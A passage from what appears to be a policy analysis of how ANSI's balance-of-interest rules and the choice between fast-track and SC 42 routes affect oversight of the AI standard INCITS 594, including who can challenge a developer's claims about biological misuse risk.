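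ANSI's rules offer some protection by requiring a balance of interests. For safety-related standards, no single interest group should normally make up more than a third of the voting committee, though it is unclear whether INCITS 594 counts as safety-related. The rule also offers less protection if the other members lack the knowledge to disagree. John Deere and Visa can outvote an AI developer, but they have little basis for disputing its account of how a model helps a novice grow a pathogen. Biologists, security researchers and staff from government institutes would be better able to challenge it.

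The route to an international standard also affects this balance. If ANSI put INCITS 594 on the fast track, many countries would first see the text at the enquiry stage, with 12 weeks to vote and comment. A proposal through SC 42 would probably take years longer, but experts from those countries could work on the drafts from the start.
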